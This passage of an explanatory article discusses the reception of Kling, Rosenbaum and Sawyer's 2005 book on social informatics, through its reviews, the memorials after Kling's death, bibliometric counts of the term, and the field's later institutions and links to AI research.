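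Corrall, a professor of librarianship and information management at Sheffield, was the warmest of the three. She called the book a landmark for the field and advised anyone who wanted to understand the research to start there. She found it clearly written and easy to navigate, and thought chapters 2 and 3 were both informative and concise. But she wrote that its "political motive comes close to unbalancing the text", and that chapters 4, 5 and 6 were too long and risked overstating their case. She thought chapter 6 was aimed more at people already in the field than at new converts.

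Wilson (2006), reviewing the book for *Information Research*, which he edited, did not recommend it as a guide to the field's nature, subject or methods. He called it a "rather odd mixture of topics" with an essentially "political" agenda of establishing social informatics as a social science discipline. It struck him as an insider's text, perhaps because it had begun at a conference of specialists. He also noted that the word "informatics" came from Russia, where in 1966 it meant the study of the structure and properties of scientific information. The word had also led Corrall to expect a focus on information, which she found lacking.

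Mason called the book a manifesto. He wrote that despite Kling's "crusading zeal", social informatics had never really become established as an academic discipline, and that its premise was rooted in 1997, when most organizations had their systems custom-built. But in the book's best-known case, Price Waterhouse bought Lotus Notes as a finished product in 1989. Mason agreed that the book was a landmark, but could not tell whether it would prove "the foundation stone of a new era or a tombstone marking its demise".

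Cullen, writing three years later in *Library Hi Tech*, found the book thorough and its warning against technological cure-alls timely, and did not complain about promotion. He thought the case studies enlivened what might have been an abstract discussion. He did not consider its thesis revolutionary, and described it as "a systematic assessment of an acknowledged imbalance". Mason also thought the basic lessons were familiar, but he concluded that the industry had learned them, whereas Cullen thought companies and governments still fell for the next cure-all despite knowing them.

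The short notice in *Program* is mostly descriptive, though its writer said the book "breaks new ground". Caryn Anderson reviewed it in *Library and Information Science Research* in 2006, and Rich Gazan in the *Journal of the American Society for Information Science and Technology* in 2007. Keith Horton and Quan Zhou each reviewed it in *The Information Society*, also in 2007. Nearly all of these journals serve librarians and information scientists. Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer had also wanted to reach computer science teachers and policy analysts, who were less likely to see the reviews.

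### Does the book spend too many pages on promotion?

The book has about 153 pages of text before the references, including 20 on general findings (chapter 2), 18 on design, 32 on policy, 22 on teaching and 40 on communicating the research. Teaching and communicating together fill about 40 percent of the text, somewhat less than the "almost half" that Wilson reported. Corrall put the teaching chapter at 40 pages, nearly twice its actual length, which makes the book look more lopsided than it is.

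Her criticism of the policy chapter is more convincing. The history of agencies and institutes takes up about 18 pages, almost as many as all the general findings, while the laptop example takes up only six. Even in the teaching chapter, the seven key ideas are covered in fewer than four pages.

The authors' stated purpose is a partial defense, since they were writing an overview for people who develop courses, teach, do research, analyze policy or fund research. Someone planning a course would want the chapter on teaching, and the word "communicating" is in the title. Wilson himself accepted that the subject was perhaps too large for any single textbook.

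The book's purpose does not justify the length of chapter 6 as easily, because that chapter is mainly for researchers, who are only one of the book's intended audiences. A funder deciding whether to support the field would have more use for evidence that the research is sound, but the book has half as many pages on the field's general findings as on communicating them. The funder could find more evidence through the references and an appendix of 19 reviews and anthologies, but following the references means going back to the literature that the authors had complained was scattered.

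Wilson and Mason both thought the book aimed to establish a new discipline. Sanfilippo and Fichman instead read it as a proposal for an interdisciplinary space where researchers work on similar problems without sharing one set of methods and theories. If they are right, Mason's remark that the discipline never took off is not quite a fair judgment of the book. But the goal Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer set in the last chapter was harder to achieve. They wanted social informatics to become "the core knowledge base for understanding computing", which would require other disciplines to adopt it.

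### Kling's death and the memorials

Kling, the field's best-known advocate, had died before the reviews appeared, and much of the early discussion of social informatics after the book came out was also about him. The seventh Human Choice and Computers conference, part of a series on computing and society, honored him in 2006 and took social informatics as its theme. Berleur, Nurminen and Impagliazzo (2006) collected the papers in *Social Informatics: An Information Society for All?* The first part discusses the meaning of social informatics, and the longer second part covers its applications. Contributors were still unsure of the field's standing. The dblp bibliography lists papers titled "Social Informatics: An Emerging Discipline?" and "Social Informatics in the Future?"

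The conference included criticism as well as tribute. In *As We May Remember*, Robbin, Lamb and colleagues (2006) remembered Kling "warts and all". They admired his insistence on evidence, but wrote that many of his "zealous predictions about computerization failed", and suggested that he may have overcompensated for other scholars' technological determinism. They also recalled arguments with him about the future in which the imagined limits of computing were often simple extensions of the present. They do not list the failed predictions, so readers cannot check how many there were or how wrong they were. The criticism is most relevant to the book's claim that ICTs rarely cause social transformations, because someone who expects the future to resemble the present will tend to underestimate large changes.

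Robbin, Lamb and colleagues also describe another book, provisionally titled *Computerization Within Societies*, which Kling had only outlined when he died. It was to be a new synthesis of the field's key ideas, treating ICTs as sociotechnical networks and borrowing part of its theory from political sociology. The opening chapters would have introduced concepts, and later ones would have applied them to workplaces, dot-com companies, scholarly communication and distance education. The outline has no chapters on promoting the field, and such a book might have given Wilson more of the guidance he wanted.

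In 2007 Margaret Elliott and Kenneth Kraemer edited an issue of *The Information Society* devoted to Kling's legacy. According to dblp's *The Information Society, Volume 23*, the issue reprinted his 1999 article *What is Social Informatics and Why Does it Matter?* over 16 pages and included a 12-page bibliography of his work. The two reviews of the book, by Horton and Zhou, were two pages each.

Later researchers have often used Kling's article rather than the book to introduce the field, probably in part because the article is much shorter. In *About Social Informatics*, the social informatics group of the Association for Information Science and Technology recommends the article and three later surveys, but not the 2005 book. In *The social informatics of knowledge*, Meyer, Shankar and colleagues (2019) asked everyone who wanted to write for their special issue to read the article, and mentioned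 the book only in a list of histories of the field.

### One field or several?

Sanfilippo and Fichman divide the field's history into four periods: foundational work before 1990, development in the 1990s, coherence from 2000 to 2005, and diversification from 2006. They place the book in the period of coherence, when Kling defined the field more concretely and worked with many of its main scholars. They extend that period two years past his death because some of his publications came out after he died and many others written soon afterwards were inspired by him or paid tribute to him.

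After 2005, researchers began to describe similar work under different names. Sanfilippo and Fichman count five: social informatics, sociotechnical research, critical informatics, the critical perspective, and social aspects of ICTs. Some researchers used several of these, while others thought one more legitimate than another. The field's guiding principles no longer included open rejection of technological determinism, which had been central to Kling's writing. Researchers kept the shared vocabulary of context, control and complexity, and continued to confirm several of the old findings.

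The two authors see a pattern in which Kling created an inclusive space for research that could splinter without him. They end by asking whether the field is heading for further diversification, with new concepts and findings, or for "numbness and extinction". They think it needs to settle its identity to thrive.

Sanfilippo and Fichman's account suggests that Kling's death was not the only cause. They report that researchers had disagreed about what to call the work from the beginning, and that labels still varied during the period of coherence. New topics and theories would probably have led researchers in different directions even if he had lived. Sanfilippo and Fichman also acknowledge that they did not cover every relevant publication or scholar, so the boundaries between their periods are approximate.

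### How much research uses the name?

For *Evolution of social informatics*, Vehovar, Smutny and Bartol (2022) searched for scholarly documents from 1985 to 2019 with the English term "social informatics" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 275, about eight a year, with a peak in 2005–2009. Mason was therefore writing during the field's busiest years, though the field was small even then. The memorial conference and special issue both fall within the peak, so part of the peak may reflect tributes to Kling rather than growing interest.

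Smutny and Vehovar (2022), in *On the Current Connection and Relation Between Health Informatics and Social Informatics*, made a similar search of two large citation databases and compared the term with "health informatics". Adding up their yearly figures gives these totals:

| Term and database | 2012–2016 | 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Social informatics, Web of Science | 33 | 50 |
| Social informatics, Scopus | 79 | 74 |
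| Health informatics, Web of Science | 1,004 | 1,675 |
| Health informatics, Scopus | 1,512 | 2,469 |

Use of the name "social informatics" rose in one database and fell slightly in the other, while use of "health informatics" grew by more than 60 percent in both. These searches do not count citations of the 2005 book or research that follows Kling's approach under another name, which Sanfilippo and Fichman thought was increasingly common.

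Others besides Kling's followers also use the name "social informatics." Smutny and Vehovar identify seven schools, in the United States, Germany, Russia, Norway, Japan, Slovenia and Britain, and date the earliest use of the term to the 1970s. Robbin, Lamb and colleagues write that European colleagues introduced Kling to the term in the early 1980s. In Germany, *Sozialinformatik* often means the use of computers in social work. Smutny and Vehovar say the American school is dominant worldwide but steadily declining. They blame the field's limited popularity on competition with many neighboring fields, translation problems, and differences among the schools.

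The name "social informatics" is so little known in medicine that a group of health researchers recently proposed it for a different field, a branch of health informatics that combines patients' social and medical data. Smutny and Vehovar wrote their article partly to object. *Družboslovna informatika v Sloveniji* (2024) reports that use of the term has stagnated in Slovenia, where it has its own tradition, as universities name programs and research groups with more marketable terms such as "internet studies" and "computational social science".

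### The center and the association today

The center that Kling directed at Indiana still exists. According to the Rob Kling Center for Social Informatics, its activities paused when he died, but several faculty members, including some of his protégés, took up the research and teaching and attracted new students. The university named the center after him in 2004. It runs seminars, hosts visiting scholars and publishes working papers. Pnina Fichman, who co-wrote the history of the field's four periods, directs it, and Rosenbaum sits on its advisory committee with faculty from business, education, political science and media. According to Indiana University's *Howard Rosenbaum*, he still works with others to raise the field's profile in information science, as Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer asked researchers to do in the book's sixth chapter.

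The association's social informatics group gives annual awards for the best papers in the field at its symposium. Meyer and colleagues developed their 2019 special issue from the 2017 symposium. Its eight articles covered subjects such as digital nomads and an archaeological project in Turkey. In one, McCoy and Rosenbaum studied the dashboards that many universities have developed, supposedly to make their decisions more transparent. They found that users' own practices made the dashboards useless for the kinds of decisions they were meant to support. In another, Pee, Pan and Cui examined friction between people and the AI systems and robots working with them in Chinese hospitals.

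In their introduction, the editors say that several of the field's insights still hold: digital technologies have multiple effects, their unintended consequences are unavoidable, some groups benefit more than others, and the results depend on the setting. These insights closely match the book's findings, but Sawyer is one of the five editors, so the agreement partly reflects his continued support for his own conclusions.

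The editors also write that the field's literature has seldom covered the costs of sharing knowledge. Yet Kling's account of Lotus Notes at Price Waterhouse was largely about those costs. The book was meant to make such earlier work easier to find, but one of its authors and his fellow editors seem to have overlooked a prominent example.

### Recent research on AI

Research from 2025 and 2026 shows little sign of the book. *Design Ltd* (2012), a paper on designing socially embedded technologies, cites it. More recent papers about AI use related ideas but take them from other sources.

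*Ontologies in Design* (2025), a paper on the assumptions built into large language models, ends by citing a 1988 article by Kling and Suzanne Iacono. They argued that the computer revolution would probably be conservative and reinforce the patterns of an "elite dominated, stratified society". Their argument is an early form of the claim that new systems favor the status quo.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes the idea of a "generative sociotechnical system" to explain how generative AI affects people and organizations. It presents this sociotechnical approach as a strength of information systems research, one of the disciplines that Kling, Rosenbaum and Sawyer wanted to persuade. Information systems had its own sociotechnical tradition, so the paper is not evidence that the book persuaded anyone.

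The broader subject is thriving in American library and information schools. *Organizational Structure and the Research of U.S. Library and Information Science Schools* (2026) sorted 15,934 of their publications since 2013 into four areas. The largest was "human-centered and social computing", with 36.4 percent, ahead of libraries and archives, with 29.2 percent. This largest area includes research on social media, critical informatics and how people interact with AI. But it also includes visualization and interactive search, which researchers can study without considering institutions or culture, so the share that meets the book's definition of social informatics must be smaller.
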